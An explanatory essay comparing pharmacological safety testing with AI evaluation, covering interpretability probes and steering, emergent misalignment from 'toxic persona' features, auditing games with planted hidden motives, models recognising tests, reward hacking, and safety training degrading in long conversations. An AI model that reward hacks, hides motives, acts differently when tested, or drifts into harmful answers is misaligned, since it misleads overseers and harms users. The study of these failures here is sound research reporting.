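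The experiments on how artemisinin becomes active explained more than the list of its targets did. In a test tube, the tagged drug attached to a parasite enzyme only when the team added haem, the iron-containing part of haemoglobin. Free iron had no detectable effect. Malaria parasites release large amounts of haem when they digest haemoglobin, so the drug becomes active in them but not in healthy red blood cells. The drug is weaker against parasites in the ring stage because they release little haem, and a mutation that prolongs this stage helps them survive. Wang and colleagues suggested treating patients for longer, or adding a compound that the parasite uses to make more haem. A partial mechanism was enough to support these proposals, though trials would still have to test them.

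### What aspirin's mechanism made possible

Aspirin shows how a better-understood mechanism can explain a drug's effects. The drug permanently disables the cyclooxygenase enzymes it attaches to. Most cells can make new enzyme, but platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, cannot because they have no nucleus. One dose therefore weakens clotting until the body has replaced its platelets, which takes about ten days. This explains why a patient can bleed more in surgery several days after taking aspirin, and why a low daily dose helps prevent second heart attacks. Aspirin's effect on the enzymes also explains why other drugs that block them, such as ibuprofen, can damage the stomach too.

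In the early 1990s researchers found a second form of the enzyme, which the body makes mainly during inflammation. Companies then designed painkillers to block this form and spare the one that protects the stomach. In a trial of about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis, published in 2000, patients on one of these drugs, rofecoxib, had about half as many ulcers and similar problems as patients on the older drug naproxen, but more heart attacks. Blocking only the second form reduces a substance that discourages clotting and leaves one that promotes it, and pharmacologists had already suggested that this might cause heart attacks. But they could not calculate the size of the risk from the mechanism. The manufacturer withdrew rofecoxib in 2004 after another trial confirmed the danger.

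### Finding causes inside a model

As a model processes each word, every layer of its network produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can record them all, but working out what they mean is difficult.

Researchers often look for features, which are patterns across many of these numbers that correspond to something recognisable, such as a topic or a tone of voice. A common tool, the sparse autoencoder, is a second network that learns to rebuild the activations from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. If h is the list of activations, the tool approximates it as a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …, where each d is a feature and each a is its strength, which is zero for most features.

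In interpretability, a probe is a simple classifier rather than a tagged molecule, and it is trained to recognise from a model's activations whether a particular thing is happening. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score by cheating instead of doing the task. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in such results. A probe can also detect information that a model contains but that doesn't affect its behaviour, much as a protein can bind artemisinin without being the reason the parasite dies.

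Steering tests whether a feature influences the model's behavior. Researchers add a multiple of the feature's direction, d, to the activations, h, while the model runs, so that h becomes h + αd. A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative α suppresses it. This is roughly like giving one drug that activates a receptor and another that blocks it, and checking whether they have opposite effects.

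### The personas behind emergent misalignment

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used these tools to investigate why training a model on insecure code or bad advice makes it misbehave on unrelated subjects. They started with a dictionary of 2.1 million features for GPT-4o. They compared the original model with nine misaligned versions on 44 prompts and picked the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most. They then steered the original model with each of these features and kept the ten that most strongly caused misaligned answers.

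The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text it is most active in quotations from morally dubious characters, and in chats it is activated by prompts that try to bypass a model's safeguards by giving the model a persona. Several of the others relate to sarcasm. Strengthening the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and suppressing it reduced such answers in the misaligned versions. The team argues that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, including villains, during its first round of training. On this account, training on bad advice strengthens the villainous characters because they make bad advice more likely, and the model then shows their other behaviour too.

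More training reversed most of the effect. Retraining the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1 per cent, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5 per cent. But the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviours had not returned to their original level even after longer retraining. The health advice seems to have suppressed the wider misbehaviour without fully undoing the effects of training on insecure code.

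Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models from three families. Training on harmful medical, legal or security advice made the models give misaligned answers 17 to 35 per cent of the time. Strengthening a single "harmful jailbreak persona" feature in Google's Gemma 3 produced a rate of 62 per cent without any such training. Strengthening a feature linked to the assistant's role had the opposite effect, reducing the rate from 22.9 to 1.7 per cent in a Llama model trained on bad medical advice. This worked less reliably on models trained on security data and did not make any of the models more coherent.

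These experiments also show why a list of changed features is not enough to identify the cause of an effect. Vetter and colleagues chose 126 features that had shifted and looked relevant, but only about a fifth of them caused misalignment when steered. The size of a feature's shift did not predict the strength of its effect. The artemisinin researchers had much the same problem with their 124 proteins, but they could not easily turn each protein up or down in a living parasite.

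The features' origin is less certain. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activated the features and found many stories of villains and domination. Training models on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but training them on AI-written questions and answers based on the documents did, at rates of up to about 10 per cent. Either the question-and-answer format or the AI's phrasing must therefore matter as well as the subject.

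### Looking for a hidden motive

The OpenAI team calls its study a relatively easy case. The researchers already knew about the misbehaviour, an AI grader could recognise it, and they could compare the model before and after a short period of training. An evaluator checking a new model may have none of these advantages.

Auditing games are meant to be a harder test. Researchers train a model to have some knowledge or behaviour that it will not reveal when asked, then see which tools can uncover it. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues credit these games to Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) and use them to test an "activation oracle", a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In one game, 20 models had each learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per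 cent for the best earlier interpretability method. It also did at least as well as the best method that uses only a model's text in two of three secret-keeping games. For that very simple method, the researchers had the model complete a message beginning with words like "The secret is".

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the tool that Anthropic used to look for unstated test awareness in Mythos Preview. One copy of a model learns to write a description of an activation, and a second copy learns to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The description scores higher when the rebuilt activation is closer to the original.

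The company also tried this tool in an auditing game with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that it had deliberately misaligned. The model had dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips, which all came from one hidden motive. To win, an AI agent acting as auditor had to identify that motive. In earlier experiments, some interpretability tools had helped auditors win by leading them to the training data that gave the model its motive. Without access to that data, auditors with the new tool won only 12 to 15 per cent of the time, compared with less than 3 per cent for auditors with other tools.

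A planted motive is probably easier to find than a real one. The people running the game know that a motive exists and what it is, so they can tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one. Nobody knows the correct answer for a newly trained model, which might have no hidden motive or several weak and inconsistent ones. Narrow training can also leave traces in the activations that are unusually easy to read. To reduce this problem, Karvonen and colleagues used secret-keeping models that, in two of the three games, were trained on data that was 90 per cent ordinary chat. But these games can be harder in one respect, because researchers may train the model specifically to keep its secret.

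### How far to trust the tools

A fluent description of a model's internal activity can be false. Anthropic reports that its tool sometimes invents details, such as a phrase about a white jacket that was absent from the text the model had read. Researchers can catch such mistakes by checking the text, but they can't check claims about the model's reasoning that way. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the training does not directly reward accurate explanations, but rewards any description from which the second copy can rebuild the activation. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across many descriptions and tries to confirm them by other methods. The tool is also too expensive to run on every word of a long transcript.

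Activation oracles have related problems. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a study of safety tasks in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may also work out what the surrounding text said and answer from that. An evaluator could then get a correct answer but learn nothing they couldn't have learned by reading the transcript.

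For years Anthropic's interpretability team aimed to explain neural networks completely, by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced on 3 December that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account has proved difficult. Tools that put activations into words have made more progress, and Anthropic already uses them for some of its monitoring of deployed models, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Lindsey says the work has become more urgent because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so evaluators can learn less from reading what it writes.

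Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, as Smith and colleagues report in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Cammarata is more optimistic about full explanations, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread early evidence as showing that networks jumble unrelated concepts, and that researchers can now understand most individual neurons even in very large models. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, knowing what each neuron responds to would not by itself explain how billions of them produce a decision, just as identifying 124 proteins did not explain how artemisinin kills.

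### Whether safety requires a mechanism

The ethicist Alex John London argued in 2019 that good evidence of results can be enough to trust AI systems that help doctors make decisions. He pointed out that doctors already rely on many treatments that nobody can fully explain. Because medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, he thinks demonstrated accuracy is a better reason to trust a system than a convincing account of how it works.

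A heart drug trial published in 1991 supports this view. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a warning sign of sudden death, so doctors expected drugs that suppress them to save lives. The two drugs in the trial did suppress the irregular heartbeats, but 63 of the 755 patients who took them died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo. Anyone who relied on the mechanism alone would have kept prescribing the drugs.

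Zittrain worries about intellectual debt because an unexplained method can fail without warning. Students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology painted a 3D-printed turtle so that a Google image classifier labelled it a rifle from every angle. The classifier was usually accurate on ordinary photographs, and its results on them had not revealed this weakness.

London's position is closer to Zittrain's than it seems, because London would also restrict a system to the tasks people have tested it on. Their disagreement matters most when nobody can enforce that restriction. Modafinil's label specifies a dose and three conditions, and a doctor who prescribes it for something else knows that the evidence is weaker. A general-purpose AI model has no such list of tested uses, and its users constantly give it tasks that no evaluator has tried. Its test results are also less trustworthy than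 a drug's if it can recognise the tests. Zittrain's objection is therefore stronger for these models than for most medicines.

Interpretability cannot yet answer that objection, but it can already give developers reason to trust a good test result less. When Wang and colleagues at OpenAI mixed bad examples into otherwise correct training data, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active with only 5 per cent bad data, but misaligned answers appeared only when the share reached at least 25 per cent. A developer who saw such a signal would have good reason to check the training data and test the model further, even if some signals proved to be false alarms. The absence of a signal is much weaker evidence because the tools miss so much, and developers should not use it to excuse a model that has behaved badly in tests.

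## Harms that appear only after long use

A test can only detect harm that occurs before the test ends. Some substances injure people after months or decades of use, and drug developers run long studies in animals and people to look for such injuries. Long use of an AI model may also cause harm that a short test would miss, because the model's behaviour or the user may change over time.

### Why traditional use misses slow poisons

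A delayed harm is easy to miss. Some substances do a little damage with each dose, so the first hundred doses seem harmless. By the time people fall ill, they may have stopped taking the remedy years earlier, and neither they nor their doctors think of it. The illness may also be common. Suppose a remedy raises the share of people who get a certain cancer from 4 in 100 to 6 in 100. Each of the six cases looks ordinary, and only a comparison with people who never took the remedy would reveal the two extra cases. Slow damage was one reason doctors took so long to blame the ergot drugs for heart valve disease.

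Traditional use is much better evidence about fast poisons than about slow ones. People soon learn to avoid a root if several neighbours die hours after eating it, but they have little chance of connecting a tea with a cancer that appears thirty years later. Even centuries more use would not help, because nobody keeps the records that could link the two. Mitchell and colleagues note that a history of use does not usually provide evidence about cancer or harm to fertility and unborn children, and does not account for unusually vulnerable people, such as those with chronic liver disease. Many supplements are also far more concentrated than the traditional preparation, so the long history of safe use is for a different product.

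Plants of the genus *Aristolochia* show that traditional use can be a very poor guide to safety. Healers in Europe and Asia used them for many centuries, and their English name, birthwort, comes from their use in childbirth. They contain aristolochic acid, which destroys the kidneys and causes cancer.

### The Belgian slimming clinic

In 1992, two women were in hospital in Brussels with failing kidneys. *Assessment of the Role of Renal Organic Anion Transporters in Drug-Induced Nephrotoxicity* reports that both had taken slimming pills for more than a year and that doctors could find no other explanation. More cases followed, and all the early patients had been to the same clinic. According to *An Integrated View of Aristolochic Acid Nephropathy*, chemists analysed the pills and found *Aristolochia fangchi* (guang fang ji in Chinese) instead of the intended herb, *Stephania tetrandra* (han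 fang ji). Researchers later found aristolochic acid attached to the DNA in patients' kidney cells, which confirmed that the substitute had reached the damaged organ.

Doctors had described kidney damage from aristolochic acid in people as early as 1964, and toxicologists knew that it caused cancer in animals. This knowledge did not protect the patients because their clinic believed it was giving them a different plant. The pills also took months to do their damage, so the clinic gave them to many women before anyone noticed.

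Published counts of the victims differ. *Contribution of biotransformation enzymes to the development of renal injury* reports about 100 Belgian patients, half of whom needed dialysis or a transplant, and about 170 cases elsewhere unconnected to the clinic. Krzykwa and colleagues (2025) report that 70 Belgians needed dialysis or a transplant.

Then doctors began to find cancers of the urinary tract in these patients. Surgeons offered to remove the kidneys and ureters (the tubes that carry urine to the bladder) of patients whose kidneys had failed completely, as a precaution. Of the 39 who agreed, 18 (46 per cent) already had cancer. Seventeen of the cancers were in the ureter or the part of the kidney that drains into it, and one was in the bladder. Another 19 had abnormal cells that were not yet cancer, and only two had normal tissue. The risk was higher in those who had taken more than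 200 grams of the herb in total. The surgeons had no comparison group, but cancers of the ureter are so rare that 17 among 39 people could not be a coincidence. The rate among everyone who took the pills was probably lower than 46 per cent, because these 39 patients all had kidney failure.

### A cause written in the DNA

Aristolochic acid leaves a pattern of mutations in tumours that can be detected even after patients have forgotten what they took. A pattern that points to a particular cause is called a mutational signature. The acid attaches mainly to adenine, one of the four bases in DNA, and when a cell copies the damaged stretch, it tends to put a thymine where the adenine was. *Mutational spectra and mutational signatures* explains that this swap is rare in urinary cancers in general but frequent in the tumours of the Belgian patients. Researchers saw the same swap when they exposed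 mouse cells to the chemical.

The signature also helped explain Balkan endemic nephropathy, a kidney disease with no known cause that had long affected farming villages near the Danube. Many people with the disease also developed urinary cancers. Doctors noticed that the villagers' kidneys looked like those of the Belgian patients, and their tumours had the same mutations. The likely source is a wild birthwort that grows among the crops and contaminates the grain. Families had eaten the bread for generations, but the cause became clear only after a slimming clinic accidentally gave people a high dose over a short time.

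Recent estimates suggest that exposure is far more widespread. Senkin, Moody and colleagues (*Geographic variation of mutagenic exposures in kidney cancer genomes*, 2024) sequenced 962 tumours of the most common type of kidney cancer, from 11 countries. They found the signature in 45 of 64 tumours from Romania, 16 of 69 from Serbia and 3 of 5 from Thailand, but rarely elsewhere. Only five of the patients were known to live in areas with Balkan nephropathy, and levels were higher in Romania, away from those areas. The researchers conclude that tens of millions of people in eastern Europe may have been exposed, from an unidentified source.

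Other groups have found the signature elsewhere at lower rates. *Mutation signatures implicate aristolochic acid in bladder cancer development* reports it in one of 11 bladder tumours from Singapore and three of 99 from China. It also occurs in some British kidney cancers. *Whole genome sequencing refines stratification and therapy of patients* notes that 88 per cent of those patients described themselves as white British, so a family connection with Asia is unlikely to explain most of the cases. A signature proves that the tissue was exposed, but not that the exposure caused that particular tumour, and it cannot show how many exposed people never became ill.

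### What two years of ginkgo did to mice

Drug companies cannot wait thirty years to learn whether a drug causes harm, so they rely on animals that age faster than people. In a repeat-dose study, a laboratory gives animals the compound every day for weeks or months at several doses, keeps an untreated group for comparison, and examines the organs under a microscope. For many drugs meant for long use, the company also runs a cancer study lasting two years, which is most of a rat's life. Bassan, Steigerwalt and colleagues (2024), in *Developing a pragmatic consensus procedure supporting the ICH S1B(R1) weight of evidence*, explain that this is usually the last animal study a company finishes before it applies for approval. Since 2022 an international guideline has let companies argue that the two-year rat study would add nothing if other evidence already shows whether the drug is likely to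 cause cancer in people. That evidence includes off-target screening and a six-month rat study, in which pathologists look for early changes such as enlarged or multiplying cells.

Supplements rarely go through such tests, but the US National Toxicology Program, a government body, has run two-year studies on a few of them. It chose ginkgo leaf extract, which people take to improve their memory, because it was very popular and there was little evidence on its long-term safety. The extract had done little in the Tox21 cell tests. The National Toxicology Program's *Toxicology and Carcinogenesis Studies of Ginkgo Biloba Extract* (2013) describes how researchers put the extract, dissolved in corn oil, directly into the stomachs of rats and mice five days a week. Each dose group had 50 males and 50 females. After three months, a preliminary study had found enlarged liver cells but no cancers. After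 two years, many of the mice had liver cancer:

| Daily dose (mg per kg of body weight) | Males with liver cell carcinoma | Males with hepatoblastoma | Females with liver cell carcinoma | Females with hepatoblastoma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 of 50 | 3 of 50 | 9 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| 200 | 31 of 50 | 28 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| 600 | 41 of 50 | 36 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| 2,000 | 47 of 50 | 38 of 50 | 44 of 50 | 11 of 50 |

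Almost half of the untreated male mice got liver cancer because this strain is prone to it, so the 31 cases in the lowest dose group would have meant little without a comparison group. Hepatoblastoma, a second type of liver cancer, is clearer evidence of harm because few untreated mice had it. The programme found "clear evidence" that ginkgo extract caused cancer in mice and "some evidence" in rats, which had a few more thyroid tumours than usual.

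The herbal industry disputed whether the result applied to people. A representative of the American Herbal Products Association told the programme's reviewers that this extract was unlike those on the US market. It contained 31 per cent flavonol glycosides and 15 per cent terpene lactones, the two groups of compounds that makers measure, while a typical product has about 24 and 6 per cent. Cynthia Rider, who presented the study, replied that products vary widely and that this one fell within the range on sale. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) later similarly judged the tested extract comparable to a more standard one, though the tested extract had at least 15 times as much ginkgolic acid, a toxic impurity (Bampidis, Azimonti and colleagues, 2024, *Safety and efficacy of a feed additive consisting of a dry extract*).

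The high dose is a more serious objection. A 70-kilogram person taking 240 milligrams a day gets about 3.4 milligrams per kilogram, so even the lowest mouse dose was nearly 60 times as high. Mice clear many chemicals faster than people do, which probably makes the real gap smaller. But nobody can say by how much, because, as Rider told Food Safety News (*Ginkgo Biloba Linked to Cancer*, 2013), the extract was too complex a mixture for the team to do full studies of what happens to it in the body.

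The mechanism may also differ between species. *Hepatotoxicity of Herbal Supplements Mediated by Modulation of Cytochrome P450* reports that ginkgo made liver cells copy their DNA, an early sign of growth, in normal mice but not in mice without a receptor called CAR. The old epilepsy drug phenobarbital also activates CAR and causes liver tumours in mice, yet people have taken it for decades without a clear rise in liver cancer. This is a good reason to doubt that the mouse figures carry over to people, but it doesn't rule out a risk. The extract also caused mutations in bacteria, and a chemical that damages DNA could cause cancer without activating CAR. A test for damaged chromosomes in mouse blood was negative in males and unclear in females.

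Human evidence does not resolve the dispute. *Clinical and genomic safety of treatment with Ginkgo biloba L. leaf extract* reports a trial in which 27 elderly people took ginkgo for six months and 20 took a placebo. The ginkgo group showed no sign of liver injury, which is reassuring about quick liver damage, but the trial was too small and short to show whether ginkgo causes cancer. The International Agency for Research on Cancer found the evidence in people inadequate and classified the extract as a possible human carcinogen, largely because of the animal results.

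### Fialuridine, which animals tolerated

Ginkgo may be more dangerous to mice than to people, whereas the antiviral drug fialuridine was more dangerous to people. Fialuridine is synthetic and resembles a building block of DNA. When the hepatitis B virus builds it into its own DNA, the virus cannot copy itself properly.

The Institute of Medicine's *Review of the Fialuridine (FIAU) Clinical Trials* (1995) describes tests of the drug as a treatment for hepatitis B. In a first trial at the US National Institutes of Health, 24 patients took it for up to four weeks. Side effects were mild and the virus almost disappeared from the blood of many patients, but it usually came back. In 1993 the researchers therefore gave the drug to 15 patients for a planned 24 weeks. The first eight weeks went well, but side effects grew worse from the ninth. In late June a patient who had already stopped taking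 the drug was admitted to hospital with liver failure. The researchers halted the trial the next day, but seven patients in all suffered severe poisoning. Five of them died, and the other two survived after liver transplants.

*Fialuridine Induces Acute Liver Failure in Chimeric TK-NOG Mice* (Xu, Nishimura and colleagues, 2014) shows that the harm depended strongly on the total dose. Five patients who took no more than 200 milligrams in total, over less than four weeks, had no sign of poisoning, while those whose livers failed had taken between 551 and 1,753 milligrams.

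Animal tests had given no warning. The patients took at most 0.25 milligrams per kilogram a day, while dogs had tolerated 3 for 90 days, monkeys 25 for 30 days, and rats 500 for 30 days. After the deaths, researchers gave rats an even higher dose for ten weeks, and their liver enzymes stayed normal, so the earlier animal studies had not simply been too short. Fialuridine probably damages mitochondria, which produce a cell's energy, and some evidence suggests that human mitochondria have a protein that lets the drug in and that mouse mitochondria lack. Xu and colleagues later tested this idea with mice whose livers consisted mostly of human cells. At a very high dose, these mice were gravely ill within four days, while ordinary mice were unharmed after 14. At a lower dose, ten times the human one, blood tests still showed liver damage in the mice with human liver cells within two weeks.

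Earlier trials in people had produced possible warnings. Several patients had raised levels of liver enzymes, which leak into the blood when liver cells die. This would be alarming in most trials, but the researchers took it as a sign of success because in hepatitis B it often means that the immune system is destroying infected cells. One man had also died four months after finishing the four-week course. The researchers suspected the drug but could not separate its effects from those of an operation he had had in the meantime.

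The Institute of Medicine found no negligence and doubted that any of its own proposals would have prevented the deaths. The consumer group Public Citizen was more critical and pointed to five deaths in earlier trials. The institute accepted only one of these, a man's death, as clearly caused by fialuridine, since most of the others had already been very ill. Because the trials had no untreated group of equally ill patients, neither side could show how many of those deaths the drug had caused. The institute recommended comparison groups for long trials, rules written in advance for telling side effects from changes in the disease, and at least six months of follow-up for drugs that might alter DNA.

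### Cannabidiol and early signs of liver damage

A trial can sometimes detect a slow harm before anyone feels ill. Many Americans take cannabidiol (CBD), a cannabis compound that does not cause a high, as an unregulated supplement. When prescribed for severe epilepsy, CBD can raise liver enzymes, usually after more than two weeks and more often at higher doses. FDA researchers wanted to know whether the smaller doses consumers take would do the same in healthy people.

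According to the FDA's *CDER Investigators Address the Safety of CBD in a Randomized Trial*, 151 adults took 250 to 550 milligrams of CBD a day for 28 days, depending on their weight, and 50 took a placebo. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew who was taking which. In the CBD group, eight people (5.6 per cent) had liver enzyme levels more than three times the upper limit of normal, compared with none on placebo. None of the eight had symptoms, and their levels returned to normal one to two weeks after they stopped taking CBD.

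The placebo group was small, so even if CBD had no effect, all eight cases would have fallen in the larger group by chance about one time in ten. The result is convincing mainly because it matches what doctors had already seen at higher doses. The trial also can't show what happens to people who take CBD for years. Their livers might adapt, or the damage might build up. CBD accumulates in rats, but Turck, Bohn and colleagues (2026) report in *Update of the statement on safety of cannabidiol as a novel food*, written for EFSA, that nobody knows whether it does so in people. To allow for such gaps, they divided a dose from 90-day animal studies by 400. This gave a provisional safe dose of about 2 milligrams a day for an adult, which is about 180 times lower than the dose in the FDA trial.

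### Models that change during a long conversation

Delayed harms from AI can appear within hours rather than years. A model's weights do not change during a conversation, but each reply depends on everything that came before it, so a model that behaves well at the start may behave differently after hundreds of messages.

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly refer someone to a crisis line when they first mentioned suicide, but break its rules after many more messages. OpenAI published the statement on the day that the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company. The statement gave no failure rates. Two months later, OpenAI estimated that its newest models followed its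 rules more than 95 per cent of the time in a set of difficult long conversations, a test it had designed and scored itself.

Comparing real long conversations with short ones can mislead, because people in distress may talk for longer and about more difficult subjects. Controlled experiments avoid this problem. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban and colleagues gave 15 models the same tasks either in one message or in pieces over several. Splitting the instructions lowered performance by an average of 39 per cent, mostly because the models became less consistent. The subject matter was identical in both conditions, so the format must have caused the drop, although the tasks measured usefulness rather than safety.

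In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu and colleagues looked for a mechanism by identifying a direction in the internal activity of three open models that corresponds to behaving like a helpful assistant. They then tracked it through simulated conversations. The models stayed close to the assistant role when they helped with code, but drifted away from it in conversations that resembled therapy or concerned the model's own nature, and were then more likely to give harmful answers. Another AI model played the user, so real conversations may drift faster or slower.

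Harms that appear only late in a conversation are much easier to study than those of a slow poison. A developer can simulate a thousand long conversations in a day and compare the model's behaviour at the tenth message with its behaviour at the five-hundredth. But the simulations have to be realistic, and Anthropic had trouble imitating long working sessions in its audit of Mythos Preview. Products that remember earlier conversations are harder to test because the relevant history may cover months.

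### Users changed by months of use

Even if a chatbot behaves consistently, someone who talks to it every evening might see less of their friends or come to depend on it for decisions. No test of the model alone can detect this, because the change is in the user.

The best-known experiment is a four-week trial by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025). The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal ones or anything they liked. At the end, people who had used the chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and they spent less time with others. Voice seemed better than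 text at first, but the advantage shrank among heavy users.

Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so heavy use may be linked to loneliness only because lonely people talk to it more. Every participant had a chatbot, so the trial also cannot show whether four weeks with one is better or worse than four weeks without. Only voice and subject were randomly assigned, so the trial supports causal conclusions only about those, and their effects were small and mixed.

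Kirk and colleagues came closer to a dose-response study in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). They steered a model's activations to vary how strongly its replies encouraged a relationship with the user. Across several randomised trials with 3,532 people, the effect did not simply rise with the dose, and people liked moderately friendly settings best. A month of regular conversations did not measurably improve their psychological health, although signs of attachment grew. Because the researchers assigned the doses at random, initial loneliness cannot explain the differences between groups. However, a month is short compared with the years that people may keep using such models.

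Users' opinions are a poor early warning of this kind of harm. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues used an AI model to screen 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that users were giving up their own judgement, for example by letting the model script their personal messages. Severe cases made up fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But users tended to rate conversations with such signs higher than other conversations. The researchers did not follow the users afterwards, so they could not tell how many came to harm.

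### Skills that fade when people stop practising

The slowest of these harms would affect a whole profession or society. If people rely on AI for a task, they may lose the skill or never learn it, and then have nothing to fall back on when the AI fails. So far researchers have measured this only in small groups, over hours to months.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The share of a doctor's patients found to have at least one adenoma is a useful early marker, because patients of doctors with a higher share are less likely to get bowel cancer later. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI system that highlights suspicious areas, and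 from then on the appointment date determined whether an examination used it.

Budzyń and colleagues compared only the examinations without AI. Doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent) in the three months before the system arrived, and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) in the three months after. The difference of 6 percentage points has a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5 and remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age, sex and other factors.

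Loss of skill is one explanation, but the number of colonoscopies also rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. Even when doctors used the AI system, they found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, compared with 28.4 per cent before it was introduced. Lost skill alone would not easily explain that drop, since the system was supposed to catch what the doctors missed. A comparison with similar centres that never introduced AI would have shown whether detection was falling there too. Three months is also a very short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, though they may have become less attentive without losing it.

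Randomised experiments give clearer evidence about learning. For *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues studied nearly 1,000 secondary-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems than students without one, but scored 17 per cent lower than those students in a later exam that nobody could use the chatbot for. A version that gave hints instead of answers avoided most of the harm. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those who could use an AI assistant were not significantly faster at the task, and they scored 50 per cent in a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for the others.

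These experiments show that AI can weaken learning when it does the work for the learner, but not that the effect lasts or that it matters if the AI is always available. Few people regret being unable to do long division quickly, but a missing skill matters much more when someone needs it to catch the AI's mistakes, as a doctor does.

### Designing tests for slow harms

A study's length should depend on how the harm might develop. The Institute of Medicine recommended basing the follow-up period partly on experience with similar drugs, and AI researchers could base theirs partly on experience with earlier models. A test of long conversations needs hundreds of messages, while a study of emotional dependence probably needs at least several months. The dependence study should also check on participants after they stop using the chatbot, because fialuridine patients continued to get worse after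 their last dose.

A comparison group is just as important, but it may become harder to find. There are nearly always people who don't take a particular drug, but once almost every student has used AI, nobody can measure what students would have learned without it. Schools and hospitals can still introduce a tool at different sites in random order and record people's skills before it arrives. A hospital could also ask doctors to do a fixed share of colonoscopies without AI and track their detection rates over time.

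Early markers can shorten the wait for evidence of harm if researchers know how to interpret them. A rise in liver enzymes was a useful warning with CBD but a misleading one with fialuridine. Possible markers for AI include a decline in users' performance when the tool is switched off, less time spent with other people, and failed attempts to cut back. Researchers should decide in advance how large a change counts as a warning, and follow some participants for longer to check whether the marker predicts harm.

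Even a well-designed study may finish after developers have replaced the model it tested. Anthropic released four versions of Claude Mythos between April and November 2026. A four-week trial fits between two releases, but a two-year study would outlast several models. The trial by Fang and colleagues used GPT-4o, which OpenAI replaced as ChatGPT's default model less than five months after the results came out. Developers could keep an old snapshot running for the participants, but the results would apply to a model that few other people still used.

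A better approach is to study features that successive models share, such as a memory of past conversations or a tendency to give answers when hints would be enough. Kirk and colleagues did something similar when they varied how strongly a model's replies encouraged a relationship with the user. Researchers can also follow people's chatbot use across models and record which version they used and when, much as studies of smoking follow smokers who change brands. This could detect a slow harm common to many models, though it would not show whether any single model was harmful.

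## Interactions between products that are safe alone

A drug that passes every test by itself can still injure someone who takes it with another product. Nobody can test every combination, so pharmacologists test each drug against a few enzymes that many drugs depend on, then predict which pairs will interact. This shortcut works well for many pairs of pure drugs, but it failed with the cholesterol drug cerivastatin and is unreliable for botanicals. AI developers have a similar problem when they connect a model to tools, stored memories and other models, and they have no shortcut as good.

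### Two kinds of interaction

In a pharmacokinetic interaction, one substance changes how much of another reaches the blood or an organ, or how long it stays there. In a pharmacodynamic interaction, both substances act on the same function of the body, even if their levels don't change. For example, aspirin stops platelets from clumping, and the blood thinner warfarin reduces the liver's output of clotting proteins. Someone who takes both can bleed dangerously at doses that would be safe separately.

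Many pharmacokinetic interactions involve the cytochrome P450 enzymes, or CYPs, found mainly in the liver and gut, which chemically alter drugs so that the body can get rid of them. One of them, CYP3A4, handles more than half of prescribed medicines, according to *Hyperforin as a Multifunctional Specialized Metabolite of Natural Origin for Chronic Diseases*. A substance that blocks CYP3A4 can make another drug build up to a poisonous level. If a substance instead makes the body produce more of the enzyme, the other drug's level falls and it may stop working.

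### St John's wort and lower drug levels

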